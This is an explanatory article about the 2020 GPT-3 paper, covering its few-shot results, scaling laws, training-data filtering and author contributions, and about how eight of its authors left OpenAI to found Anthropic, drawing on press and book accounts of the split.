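# The authors of the GPT-3 paper and their move to Anthropic

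## The GPT-3 paper and its 31 authors

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, a large language model built by the AI company OpenAI, in May 2020. A large language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting its next piece. The paper has 31 authors, some of whom soon left to found or join Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors. According to reports from Anthropic's first year, eight of the 31 worked there: Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan, Jack Clark and Amanda Askell.

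A language model consists largely of parameters, numbers that training adjusts, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. In pre-training, the main training run, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of writing. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as the largest earlier "non-sparse" model, Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which has 17 billion. A non-sparse model uses all its parameters on every token. Sparse models, which use only a small fraction of their parameters at a time, had already reached 100 billion.

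### What the paper showed

In 2020 the standard way to make a language model good at a task was fine-tuning, a second round of training on thousands of examples of that task. Brown and colleagues instead left the model's parameters fixed and put a few solved examples into the prompt, the text that the model has to continue. They then added an unsolved example and scored the continuation. For translation, the prompt might hold several English sentences with their French versions, followed by one English sentence alone. This is called few-shot learning. It is called one-shot when the prompt has a single solved example, and zero-shot when it has only an instruction. GPT-3's prompt holds 2,048 tokens, which is typically enough for 10 to 100 examples.

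TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, shows the effect. GPT-3 had to answer without searching any documents. It got 64.3% right with no examples in the prompt, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Google's fine-tuned T5-11B scored 50.1% without documents, and a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents scored 68.0%. A bug had left some test material in GPT-3's training data, but leaked answers probably do not explain the result, because GPT-3 scored 71.3% on the questions with no detectable overlap. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) now counts TriviaQA among the saturated tests, which are no longer useful for comparing the best models. GPT-3 was weaker on Natural Questions, another question set, where it scored 29.9% against 36.6% for the best fine-tuned model working without documents. It also did little better than chance at judging whether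 one sentence implies another.

The larger finding was that bigger models gained more from the examples in their prompts. The team trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and across 42 benchmarks the few-shot scores rose faster with size than the zero-shot scores did. Earlier research had measured how a model's error falls as its size, data and computing power grow. These patterns, called scaling laws, had given the team reason to expect gains, and GPT-3's error stayed close to the predicted curve as computing power increased another hundredfold. The authors did not settle whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from pre-training.

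An appendix to the paper lets a reader work out how much computation this took. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, and the authors multiply by three to cover it. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ operations

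T5-11B had taken about a tenth of that. This calculation leaves out the attention operation, which relates tokens to one another and usually adds less than 10% to the total.

### The prize and the press statement

In December 2020 the paper won one of three best-paper awards at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that accepted 1,898 of 9,467 submissions that year (NeurIPS, 2020). The programme entry for Brown and colleagues calls the award "Outstanding Paper". The committee praised the paper for a "very surprising result" that would probably last and for a discussion of social impact that other researchers could learn from (NeurIPS, 2020).

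The peer reviewers were less united. NeurIPS published their four reviews under the paper's title, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). One reviewer recommended the paper for the best-paper award. Another thought it worth accepting but short on scientific insight, since the main change from GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, was scale. A third pointed out that only a few large laboratories could reproduce the work. This may partly explain why the authors' later moves attracted attention, since very few people in 2020 had trained a model of this size.

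OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, a conference press statement with the same title as the paper, includes a forecast that has aged badly. "We are probably approaching the limits of scaling," the authors wrote, adding that GPT-3 would need new ideas. In the paper, they had argued more narrowly that a model trained purely to predict text would probably run into the limits of that objective.

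Scaling continued. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, a trend that implies roughly 10,000-fold growth in total. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for Grok 4, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 1,600 times as many as GPT-3's. The authors were more accurate about the need for new ideas. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, came out in September 2024. Since then, the best scores on Epoch AI's capability index have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

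### Who the authors were

The press statement also gives each author's post at the time. Sorted by their main credit in the paper, with their places in the author list, the 31 were:

| Main work on GPT-3 | Author | Place | Post in December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and training the models | Tom Brown | 1 | Researcher, efficient scaling |
| | Benjamin Mann | 2 | Software engineer, data and infrastructure |
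| | Nick Ryder | 3 | Researcher, systems and scaling |
| | Prafulla Dhariwal | 6 | Research scientist, generative models |
| | Rewon Child | 15 | Formerly on OpenAI's Algorithms team |
| | Aditya Ramesh | 16 | Researcher, language and vision |
| | Daniel Ziegler | 17 | Research engineer, AI alignment |
| | Jeffrey Wu | 18 | Researcher, learning from humans |
| | Mark Chen | 21 | Research scientist, generative models |
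| | Scott Gray | 24 | Research engineer, low-level software |
| Tasks and testing | Melanie Subbiah | 4 | Formerly at OpenAI; PhD student, Columbia |
| | Arvind Neelakantan | 7 | Researcher, language and reasoning |
| | Pranav Shyam | 8 | Researcher, unsupervised learning |
| | Tom Henighan | 14 | Research engineer, generative models |
| Analysis of scaling | Jared Kaplan | 5 | Professor, Johns Hopkins; OpenAI consultant |
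| | Sam McCandlish | 28 | Team leader, science of scaling |
| Policy, ethics and human evaluation | Girish Sastry | 9 | Policy researcher, capabilities and misuse |
| | Amanda Askell | 10 | Research scientist, evaluation |
| | Sandhini Agarwal | 11 | Policy researcher, fairness and bias |
| | Ariel Herbert-Voss | 12 | Research scientist; PhD student, Harvard |
| | Gretchen Krueger | 13 | Policy manager |
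| | Jack Clark | 26 | Policy director |
| Computing clusters | Clemens Winter | 19 | Research engineer, distributed systems |
| | Christopher Hesse | 20 | Engineer, research tools |
| | Eric Sigler | 22 | Software engineer, supercomputing |
| | Mateusz Litwin | 23 | Software engineer, supercomputing |
| | Benjamin Chess | 25 | Engineering manager, supercomputing |
| | Christopher Berner | 27 | Head of compute |
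| Direction and advice | Alec Radford | 29 | Researcher, generative models |
| | Ilya Sutskever | 30 | Co-founder and chief scientist |
| | Dario Amodei | 31 | Vice president of research |

OpenAI describes Kaplan as a physics professor who consulted for the company, and NeurIPS lists Kaplan under Johns Hopkins alone, so Kaplan was apparently never an ordinary employee. OpenAI used the past tense for Subbiah, who had started a doctorate that year, and for Child's time on the Algorithms team, so at least two authors outside the Anthropic group had already moved on. All eight who went to Anthropic still appear with current OpenAI roles.

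Brown is listed first, but a footnote marks Brown, Mann, Ryder and Subbiah as equal contributors, so readers can infer little from the order of those four names about who did more. *Trends in Equal-Contribution Authorship* (2026), a study of biomedical papers, found such marks mostly on names at the start of the list. *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (Pei, Yang and Wu, 2025) explains that in computer science the first author is usually the main contributor and the last is the senior supervisor. The GPT-3 paper fits that custom, with Amodei, who "designed and led the research", listed last.

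### The contributions statement

The contributions statement at the end of the paper, which lists who did what, is better evidence than the order of the names. It has 26 entries, most of them a single line, and each pairs a task with between one and ten names. It contains no percentages, hours or ranking of the tasks. Where seven people share an entry, a reader cannot tell how they split the work. The verbs help a little, since some people "led" while others "assisted" or "advised".

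The number of entries an author has in the contribution statement does not show how much they contributed. Ziegler and Wu appear only once each, but their entry covers implementing the large-scale models and their training infrastructure, which was arguably the core of the project. Contribution statements in general also call for caution because, as Pei and colleagues note, research teams report their own contributions, and the senior or corresponding author often decides what to include.

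The statement clarifies what "equal contribution" meant. Brown, Mann and Ryder all worked on the training infrastructure and ran pre-training experiments. Subbiah is listed for neither, but is named first among the eight people who built the test tasks and the software that supported them.

### What the other 23 did

People who did not join Anthropic in its first year did much of the engineering. Ryder helped write the paper, in addition to the work shared with Brown and Mann. Dhariwal helped build the large models, wrote an early version of the codebase, and found the memory savings that let the team train entirely in half precision, which uses 16 bits per number instead of the usual 32. Ramesh experimented with loss scaling, which keeps very small numbers from being rounded to zero in half precision.

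GPT-3 was too big for one chip, and Child and Chen developed an early version of the method for splitting it across many. Child and Gray contributed the sparse transformer, a design in which some layers relate each token only to part of the surrounding text. GPT-3 alternates these layers with ordinary ones. It still counts as a non-sparse model because that label refers to parameters. Gray also wrote fast kernels, the low-level routines that run on graphics chips. The paper jointly credits Chess, Winter, Sigler, Hesse, Litwin and Berner with optimising OpenAI's computing clusters to run the largest models efficiently.

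Radford's credits include work from before GPT-3. The authors write that Radford "originally demonstrated" that few-shot learning, the phenomenon in the paper's title, occurs in language models. For GPT-3, Radford worked with Mann on the training data, which included 45 terabytes of compressed web text that filtering cut to 570 gigabytes. Radford also suggested tasks, helped write the paper and showed the benefit of weight decay, a method that discourages large parameter values. The authors describe Sutskever as an early advocate of scaling up models like GPT-3 who advised Shyam, Dhariwal, Child, Radford and Ramesh. These two entries suggest that the ideas behind GPT-3 did not all come from people who moved to Anthropic.

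For testing, Subbiah and Neelakantan implemented beam search, which generates text by tracking several possible continuations, four in GPT-3's case, and then choosing one. Shyam worked on SuperGLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, and helped relate the results to earlier research on few-shot learning.

The policy researchers' work fills a substantial part of the paper:

- Agarwal ran the analysis of fairness and representation. Of 388 occupations tested, GPT-3 was more likely to follow 83% with a male word than with a female one.
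- Herbert-Voss analysed the threat of malicious use. The team had watched forums where people discuss fraud and disinformation, and found talk of GPT-2 after its release in 2019 but no successful use since.
- Krueger edited the policy sections and red-teamed them, which means attacking them to find weak points.
- Sastry ran the human evaluations with Askell. Participants tried to tell GPT-3's short news articles from real ones and were right about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Sastry also helped build the test tasks.

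Agarwal and Sastry, with Radford and Ryder, were among the ten people who wrote the paper.

Some of the people who knew how GPT-3 was developed are not among the paper's 31 authors. OpenAI attributed GPT-3 to its authors "and many others at OpenAI and elsewhere", and the paper's acknowledgements name some of them. David Luan gave initial support in scaling up the project. Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano took part in early discussions of language-model scaling. Greg Brockman, Michael Petrov, Brooke Chan and Chelsea Voss helped run evaluations, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor suggested tasks, and Long Ouyang advised on the design of the human experiments. The authors also thanked OpenAI's infrastructure and supercomputing teams as a whole.

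## What the eight who went to Anthropic did on GPT-3

The contributions statement has five entries each for Benjamin Mann, Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei, four each for Tom Brown and Jared Kaplan, two each for Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, and one for Tom Henighan. The work included engineering and tasks closer to social science.

### Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann

Brown and Mann were among the seven people who built the large models and the infrastructure for training them, and among the four who ran the pre-training experiments. GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each. To spread them over many chips, Brown and colleagues put different layers (GPT-3 has 96) on different chips and also split the large matrix multiplications within each layer. They arranged the pieces to keep traffic between chips low.

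Pre-training also requires choosing settings such as the batch size, which is the amount of text a model processes between adjustments to its parameters. The team chose the batch size by measuring how much the suggested adjustments varied from one sample of text to another. The smallest of the eight models used half a million tokens per batch, and GPT-3 used 3.2 million. Each run began with batches of 32,000 tokens and built up to the full size over the first few billion tokens of training.

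Brown and Mann also helped build the test tasks. Brown was one of the ten people who wrote the paper. Mann was not, but the paper's contributions section credits him twice more, for work on the training data.

### The training data

Mann and Alec Radford collected and filtered the data, removed duplicates and checked for overlap with the tests. Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose quality varies widely. The team picked out the better pages with a classifier, a simple statistical program trained to tell curated text from raw Common Crawl. The curated text included Wikipedia, books from the web, and WebText, a collection of pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts.

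The classifier gave each page a score between 0 and 1. The team then drew a random number for each page and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 minus the score. The numbers came from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small values and a few large ones. With the team's setting of 9, the chance of keeping a page works out as:

chance of keeping = 1 / (2 − score)⁹

The filter always kept pages with a perfect score. A page that scored 0.9 had a 42% chance of being kept, one that scored 0.5 had a 2.6% chance, and one that scored 0 had about a 0.2% chance. The team kept a few low-scoring pages so that the model would also train on text unlike the curated sources. This filtering reduced the model's error on a range of other texts.

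Removing near-duplicates cut the data by about another 10%. The team also sampled the best sources more often. WebText2, a larger version of WebText, made up less than 4% of the available tokens but 22% of the training mix. Training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times on average, but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. Mann wrote the code for sampling without replacement, which uses every passage in a source once before repeating any.

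A web archive may well contain the questions that researchers later use to test a model, so the team searched the training data for any run of 13 words that also appeared in a test, ignoring capitals and punctuation. They removed each match along with a 200-character window around it, except for runs that matched more than ten documents, which were mostly stock phrases and legal boilerplate. They also threw out leftover pieces shorter than 200 characters, and whole documents that the cuts had split into more than ten pieces.

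The filter had a bug that made it fail on long documents such as books. The team discovered this after GPT-3 had finished training, and training it again would have cost too much, so Brown and colleagues estimated how much the leak had affected the results. For each test, they removed every question that overlapped with the training data, then compared the score on the remaining questions with the original score. They removed more than half of the questions in a quarter of the tests, but most scores barely changed.

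The exceptions included several tests that the team dropped because the training data contained nearly all of their text. They also marked two other results with an asterisk. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, GPT-3 scored three points lower on the clean questions. The other result was for the Winograd puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, 132 of which were in the training data. They acknowledged that the method could miss some memorisation, because the clean questions might be easier than the ones they removed.

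### Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish

According to the statement, Kaplan and McCandlish "initially predicted" that a giant language model would keep improving. They had led the research behind that prediction, which they and eight colleagues published in January 2020 as *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. All ten also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, and five of them went to Anthropic: Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan, Brown and Amodei.

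The study measured a model's error by its loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls with size in a regular way:

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters, excluding the embeddings, which represent each token in the vocabulary and each position in the text. The formula applies when data is plentiful and the model is trained until it stops improving.

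The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1.93 for one with 15 billion. The larger model's loss is 16% lower because 10 to the power −0.076 is about 0.84. The smaller model assigns the correct next token a probability of about 10%, as a geometric average, and the larger one about 14%. Each further tenfold increase in size cuts the loss by another 16%.

Applying this to GPT-3 took some confidence, because the largest model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's total, and Kaplan and colleagues said they had no solid theory to explain the pattern. They also showed that their formulas would eventually contradict each other, because the recommended amount of data grew too slowly to support the predicted gains. They expected this to happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten. (One petaflop/s-day is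 a day of computation at 10¹⁵ operations per second.) GPT-3 used 3,640, already within that range. The prediction still held, although Brown and colleagues thought the curve might be bending slightly.

Kaplan and McCandlish also studied in-context learning curves, which show how accuracy changes as the prompt includes more solved examples. In one task the model had to remove stray symbols from a word, turning "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" into "succession". GPT-3 got 8% right with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with 100. Smaller models improved much less. On LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, a fill-in-the-blank prompt with solved examples raised GPT-3's accuracy by about 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20. The pair's work provided a reason to build GPT-3 and much of the evidence for the paper's main finding, that larger models make better use of examples.

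### How later research changed the advice on data

In the 2020 study, Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers with ten times the computation to make their model about five times as large but use only about twice as much data. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to large models such as GPT-3, which trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 1.7 per parameter.

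In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues showed that GPT-3 had been trained on too little data. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times when compute grows tenfold. They estimated that a model of GPT-3's size should train on about 4 trillion tokens, more than twelve times what GPT-3 had.

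Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training took as much computation as that of Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, but Chinchilla did better on almost every test. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the computation used to train GPT-3 would have suited a model of about 51 billion parameters trained on about 1 trillion tokens.

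Researchers disagree about why the original advice was wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the adjustments to the parameters shrink during training. The 2020 study used the same schedule length for every model, which made shorter training look less effective than it was. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the error to studying mainly small models and leaving embeddings, which make up a large share of a small model, out of the parameter count. In the 2020 study, the best model size grew as computation to the power 0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at about 0.5. When Pearce and Song applied the 2020 study's choices to the Chinchilla formula, they got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained a few tiny models and found that the schedule mattered less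 than how parameters were counted, which favours their explanation, at least at that scale.

The 2020 formula let model size and data interact. The Chinchilla formula has separate terms for them, which implies that extra data reduces the loss of small and large models by the same amount. In *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta restored the interaction by adding it to the Chinchilla formula, which made the formula's predictions 1.5 to 3 times as accurate.

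### Tom Henighan

Henighan has one entry, for the test tasks. McCandlish's entry for leading the analysis of scaling also lists Henighan as one of two people McCandlish advised. In the earlier scaling study, Henighan ran the experiments on LSTMs, an older kind of neural network. The LSTMs predicted words near the start of a passage as well as transformers, the kind of network used in GPT-3, but predicted later words less well than transformers did.

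The team invented some of the tasks it tested GPT-3 on, such as arithmetic problems written out in words. Given solved examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit additions and about 10% of five-digit ones. The next-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved only about half of the two-digit problems. To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, the team searched its training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17. GPT-3's mistakes also looked like errors in calculation, such as not carrying a 1.

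### Jack Clark and Amanda Askell

Clark led the analysis of ethical impacts, which covered bias, human evaluations and wider effects on society, and advised the five other policy researchers. When the researchers tested how GPT-3 linked gender to occupations, they also tried adding the word "competent" before the occupation. This nearly doubled the average lean towards male words on their logarithmic scale, while adding "incompetent" made almost no difference.

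They also had seven models describe people of different races, and rated the words as positive or negative. Words about Black people had the lowest ratings in five of the seven models. Brown and colleagues warned that these ratings can reflect the subject of a text rather than its attitude, since a passage about slavery will contain many negative words. They called the whole analysis preliminary.

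Professional threat analysts told Clark's team that they had seen no clear change in the operations of state-backed groups since GPT-2 came out. The team still expected misuse to become a bigger problem, and suspected that researchers would eventually build models reliable enough to attract malicious users.

Askell and Girish Sastry ran the human evaluations, chiefly the news-article test. The researchers took 25 headlines and subtitles from the news site newser.com, gave each of the eight models three real articles as examples, and had it write an article of about 200 words for each headline. Each model wrote five versions per headline, and a program chose the one closest in length to the real article so that nobody could pick the best by hand.

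About 80 people in the United States judged each model's articles. Each person read 25 articles, roughly half of them real, and rated how likely it was that a human or a machine had written each one. Another group read deliberately bad articles from a small control model, which showed whether participants were paying attention. The researchers recruited 718 people in all and excluded 97 who failed an internet check.

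| Source of the machine-written articles | Correct answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Control model | 86% | 83–90% |
| Smallest model (125 million parameters) | 76% | 72–80% |
| Second-largest model (13 billion) | 55% | 52–58% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 52% | 49–54% |

These percentages leave out "I don't know" answers. The result for GPT-3 is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, even though people spent longer on articles from larger models. A smaller follow-up used 12 Reuters stories and machine-written articles of about 500 words. Participants were right 88% of the time for the control model and 52% of the time for GPT-3, the same GPT-3 result as in the first test.

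The experiment was limited because participants had to judge the articles without looking anything up, even though factual errors were one of the main signs of machine writing. Their accuracy also varied widely, from 12% on GPT-3's most convincing article, about a split in the United Methodist Church, to 61% on its least convincing.

### Dario Amodei

Amodei designed and led the research, and shares credit for building the models, running the pre-training experiments, creating the test tasks and writing the paper. This suggests that Amodei, a vice president of research, did hands-on technical work as well as management. On the earlier scaling study, Amodei was credited with guidance throughout the project.

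### Did "the team that built GPT-3" leave?

People often say that the team that built GPT-3 left OpenAI to start Anthropic. The contributions statement allows a rough check:

| Work on GPT-3 | People credited | Of whom went to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting gains from scale | 2 | 2 |
| Studying in-context learning | 2 | 2 |
| Pre-training experiments | 4 | 3 |
| Test tasks | 8 | 6 |
| Writing the paper | 10 | 6 |
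| Collecting and filtering data | 2 | 1 |
| Human evaluations | 2 | 1 |
| Large models and training infrastructure | 7 | 3 |
| Computing clusters | 6 | 0 |

The 26 entries contain 63 credits, not counting people named only as recipients of advice. The eight have 28 of these, or 44%, although they made up 26% of the authors. Entries with more names count for more in this total. If every entry counts equally and is split evenly among the people in it, the eight's share is 37%. By either measure they did more than their numbers would suggest, but less than half of the credited work. Fourteen of the entries include none of them.

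A count of credits can't measure how long a task took, how hard it was or whether anyone else could have done it. Designing and leading the whole project counts as one credit, the same as working on the computing clusters. Someone who thinks leadership mattered most could reasonably give the eight a much larger share, while someone who thinks the hardest part was getting a model this large to run at all could give them a smaller one, because others wrote the fast chip routines, found the memory savings and developed the first method of splitting the model across chips.

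The claim is literally wrong, because four of the seven people who built the large models and their training infrastructure were not among the eight. It is closer to true of the direction and research, because the eight included the project's leader, both people who had predicted that scaling would work, and three of the four who ran the pre-training experiments.

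## When and why the group left OpenAI

In June 2020, the month after the paper came out, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through its first commercial product, an API that let other companies' software send text to the model and receive its output. Six months later Dario Amodei resigned to start a new company with several colleagues.

Explanations of the split mostly concern Amodei's relations with other leaders: chief executive Sam Altman, co-founder and current president Greg Brockman, and then-chief scientist Ilya Sutskever.

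### The departures

Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the *Wall Street Journal*, in a 2026 article based on interviews and republished by To Vima, write that a group formed around Dario Amodei towards the end of 2020. His sister Daniela Amodei, a manager at OpenAI, led the exit negotiations. Altman went to Dario's house to ask him to stay.

In September 2026 Kevin Roose published another account in *The Atlantic*, based on more than 150 interviews and unpublished emails and chat logs. According to a Chinese summary by the technology outlet QbitAI (2026), seven people used a secret Slack group to plan which researchers to take, where to find money and how many chips they would need. They called the negotiations "The Divorce". The two sides discussed how many employees the group could take, how long each would avoid recruiting the other's staff, whether the group could keep internal research, and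 whether either side could criticise the other in public.

OpenAI told its staff about the departures at a meeting in December. *Organizational update from OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2020) quoted Amodei as thanking Altman and saying that everyone shared "the same goal of safe artificial general intelligence". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. According to Long Yue (2026), who summarised Roose's article for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, Jack Clark typed "I love you all" into the chat at the end of the meeting. Seven people's screens then went black because OpenAI had removed them from the call, closed their email and Slack accounts and locked their laptops remotely, Long Yue wrote.

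The company announced Amodei's departure publicly on 29 December but did not name the "handful" of colleagues going with him. Forum users worked out some of the names from LinkedIn profiles and private reports, so the evidence for the dates varies:

| Date | Event | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | OpenAI introduces GPT-3 | Official statement |
| June 2020 | OpenAI launches the API | Official statement ("soon afterward"); a later book gives the month |
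| December 2020 | Staff learn that Dario Amodei is leaving | Official statement |
| December 2020 | Seven people, including Clark, lose access to OpenAI's systems | Press account from 2026 |
| 29 December 2020 | OpenAI announces Amodei's departure | Official statement |
| December 2020 | Daniela Amodei leaves | LinkedIn profile, cited on a forum |
| Following weeks | News spreads that Brown, Mann, McCandlish and Henighan have left | Forum report without exact dates |
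| January 2021 | Nicholas Joseph, who was not a GPT-3 author, leaves | LinkedIn profile, cited on a forum |
| February 2021 | Amanda Askell leaves | LinkedIn profile, cited on a forum |
| Early 2021 | The group founds Anthropic | Press accounts, which give only the year |
| Spring 2021 | Anthropic launches publicly with $124 million | Press report at the time |

Long Yue writes that the seven people on the December call founded Anthropic. If so, Brown and McCandlish also left that day, and the forum report reached the public late. Jared Kaplan's departure is harder to date because Kaplan was a consultant.

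Tech Brew covered the launch in *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup*. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the investment round, which was 6.5 times the size of an average first major round. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, also invested. Daniela Amodei said the company would focus on research for the next few months.

### Trust in OpenAI's leaders

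Dario Amodei says he left because he did not trust the people in charge. In an interview that The Decoder reported in *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer*, he said that it does not work to have a boss "whose motivations are not sincere, who's not an honest person". He had led the GPT-3 project, but people above him made the main decisions about governance, safety studies and releases. He also told Bloomberg in June 2026 that there is no point in arguing when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them", as Business Today (2026) quoted in *Why argue with someone when you don't have*.

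Amodei now runs a competitor, so these statements need supporting evidence from the time. The best evidence is an email he sent to Brockman, Sutskever and other executives in December 2017, when Elon Musk was withdrawing from OpenAI and the company needed money. Five people told Roose that Brockman and Sutskever had proposed an auction in which governments would bid for rights to OpenAI's future AGI. The two men reasoned that governments would eventually take technology that powerful from a private company anyway. According to Long Yue, Amodei replied that the plan would intensify an arms race, might lead to human rights abuses and would destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy.

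Hagey and Jin describe a different origin for the plan. They write that an adviser hired by Amodei gave a presentation about international coordination on AI, and Brockman saw a way to raise funds in it. Amodei thought selling AGI to rivals such as Russia and China would be close to treason, and he considered quitting. An OpenAI spokesperson told *The Atlantic* that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. Although the two sides disagree about what the plan was, the email shows that Amodei had serious objections to his colleagues' judgement three years before he left.

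His complaints about Altman began soon afterwards. In early 2018, Hagey and Jin write, Amodei agreed to stay on the condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told those two they could fire Altman if they thought he was doing a bad job. According to Roose, Amodei began keeping a list of times he believed Altman had misled him. One concerned a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. OpenAI had committed in its charter to stop competing with a safer AGI project and help that project instead. Amodei thought this would most likely happen through a takeover, so he wanted to make sure Microsoft could not veto one. Altman told him that Microsoft would not agree, and Amodei added this to his list.

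These incidents make it hard to believe that Amodei invented the distrust after founding a rival. But they don't establish that Altman was dishonest, because most are known only through people who took a side.

### Safety

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, attributes the split to a disagreement over the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation, which Amodei and his co-founders took much more seriously than Altman and the other executives did. Several former employees gave a similar explanation to Beatrice Nolan for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (*Fortune*, 2026). They said the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders were neglecting safety and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology.

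In its December 2020 statement, OpenAI said that the new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Altman added that the company's research on safety had never been stronger. Mira Murati, who took over research, products and partnerships, argued that using models carefully in products was a way to learn how to deploy them safely.

In a LessWrong thread called *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, one commenter wondered what research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) was left at the company. Another replied that Jan Leike had recently joined to lead its alignment team. OpenAI was still hiring for this work, so it would be too strong to say that it had given up on safety in 2020.

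Hagey and Jin report that Amodei wrote a memo in his last weeks at OpenAI describing two kinds of AI company. A "market" company, such as OpenAI, tries to improve the world by selling useful products. A "public-good" company does safety research and deals with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. Amodei thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. The memo fits OpenAI's description of the new project, which suggests that both sides saw the split partly as a dispute over how much a laboratory should sell.

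### Power and credit

Some of the former employees who spoke to Nolan said personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei also played a part. Hagey and Jin give this much more weight. When OpenAI began to develop its GPT models, Brockman wanted to join the work. Dario Amodei, then research director, refused. Daniela Amodei, who led the language project with Alec Radford, offered to step down rather than let Brockman in. Dario Amodei then told a staff meeting that Radford did not want to work with Brockman, which mortified Radford.

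Dario Amodei also felt that he received too little recognition. In 2018 he was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman had planned a meeting with Barack Obama without telling him. In November 2019, when Amodei asked to become vice president of research, Altman promised the board that Amodei would get as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. A few months later Altman accused Dario and Daniela Amodei of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, and said he had heard this from another executive. Daniela Amodei called in that executive, who knew nothing about it, and Altman then denied having said it. By March 2020 relations were so bad that Altman asked the executives to review one another, and Brockman's review of Daniela Amodei started another fight.

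When Altman asked Amodei to stay at the end of that year, Amodei said that he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. These demands could have come from a desire for power or from a belief that the chief executive was unreliable on safety. The two motives were probably mixed, because Amodei believed that the technology was dangerous and that the wrong people controlled it, so who was in charge was also a question of safety.

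Brockman has a different explanation, based on a conversation in early 2016 at the house where the Amodeis lived. Brockman argued that AI developers should tell all Americans what was coming. Dario Amodei thought they should tell the government first about sensitive subjects such as the speed of progress. Brockman later came to see this as a basic difference in philosophy between OpenAI and Anthropic. He may be right, but the disagreement is hard to connect with the decision to leave nearly five years later, especially since Amodei joined OpenAI a few months after the conversation.

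### Did the release of GPT-3 cause the split?

People on online forums repeated a rumour that the group left partly because of how OpenAI handled the release of GPT-3, though one of them called it hearsay. The release could not have been the original cause, because Amodei had considered quitting in 2017 and the executives were fighting over their reviews before the paper came out.

Participants have since described disagreements about GPT-3's release. Amodei named release strategy among the decisions that people above him made. According to Long Yue, he asked Altman for the list of approved customers while OpenAI was testing GPT-3 privately with a selected group. Altman sent a list, and Amodei later complained that he had found a longer one that Altman had not mentioned.

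Hao reports that after GPT-2, Amodei argued for scaling up language models as fast as possible but delaying their release, so that OpenAI could use its lead to work on safety. Altman agreed at the time. But OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 within a month of publishing the paper, which made that plan hard to carry out. The release may well have deepened Amodei's distrust, but the evidence does not support treating it as the main reason for the split.

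### A shared belief in scaling

Tom Brown connects the founding of Anthropic with research on scaling. In 2014, friends told Brown that AI might reach human-level intelligence within 50 years, IANS (2026) reported in *Friends' AI warning changed Anthropic CEO's career*. Brown, an engineer, thought the idea sounded crazy but would matter more than anything else in history if it were true. After a period of self-study, Brown became one of OpenAI's first 20 employees. In 2019, research on scaling laws convinced Brown and colleagues that the breakthrough was less than ten years away. Brown said this "ended up leading to the founding of Anthropic".

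Belief in scaling can't explain the departure by itself, because the people who stayed shared it. In Hao's account, Sutskever was keen to scale up and Altman wanted to go as big as possible. The research made the existing disagreements more urgent. Someone who expects human-level AI in under ten years has a stronger reason to leave over bad management than someone who expects it in 50.

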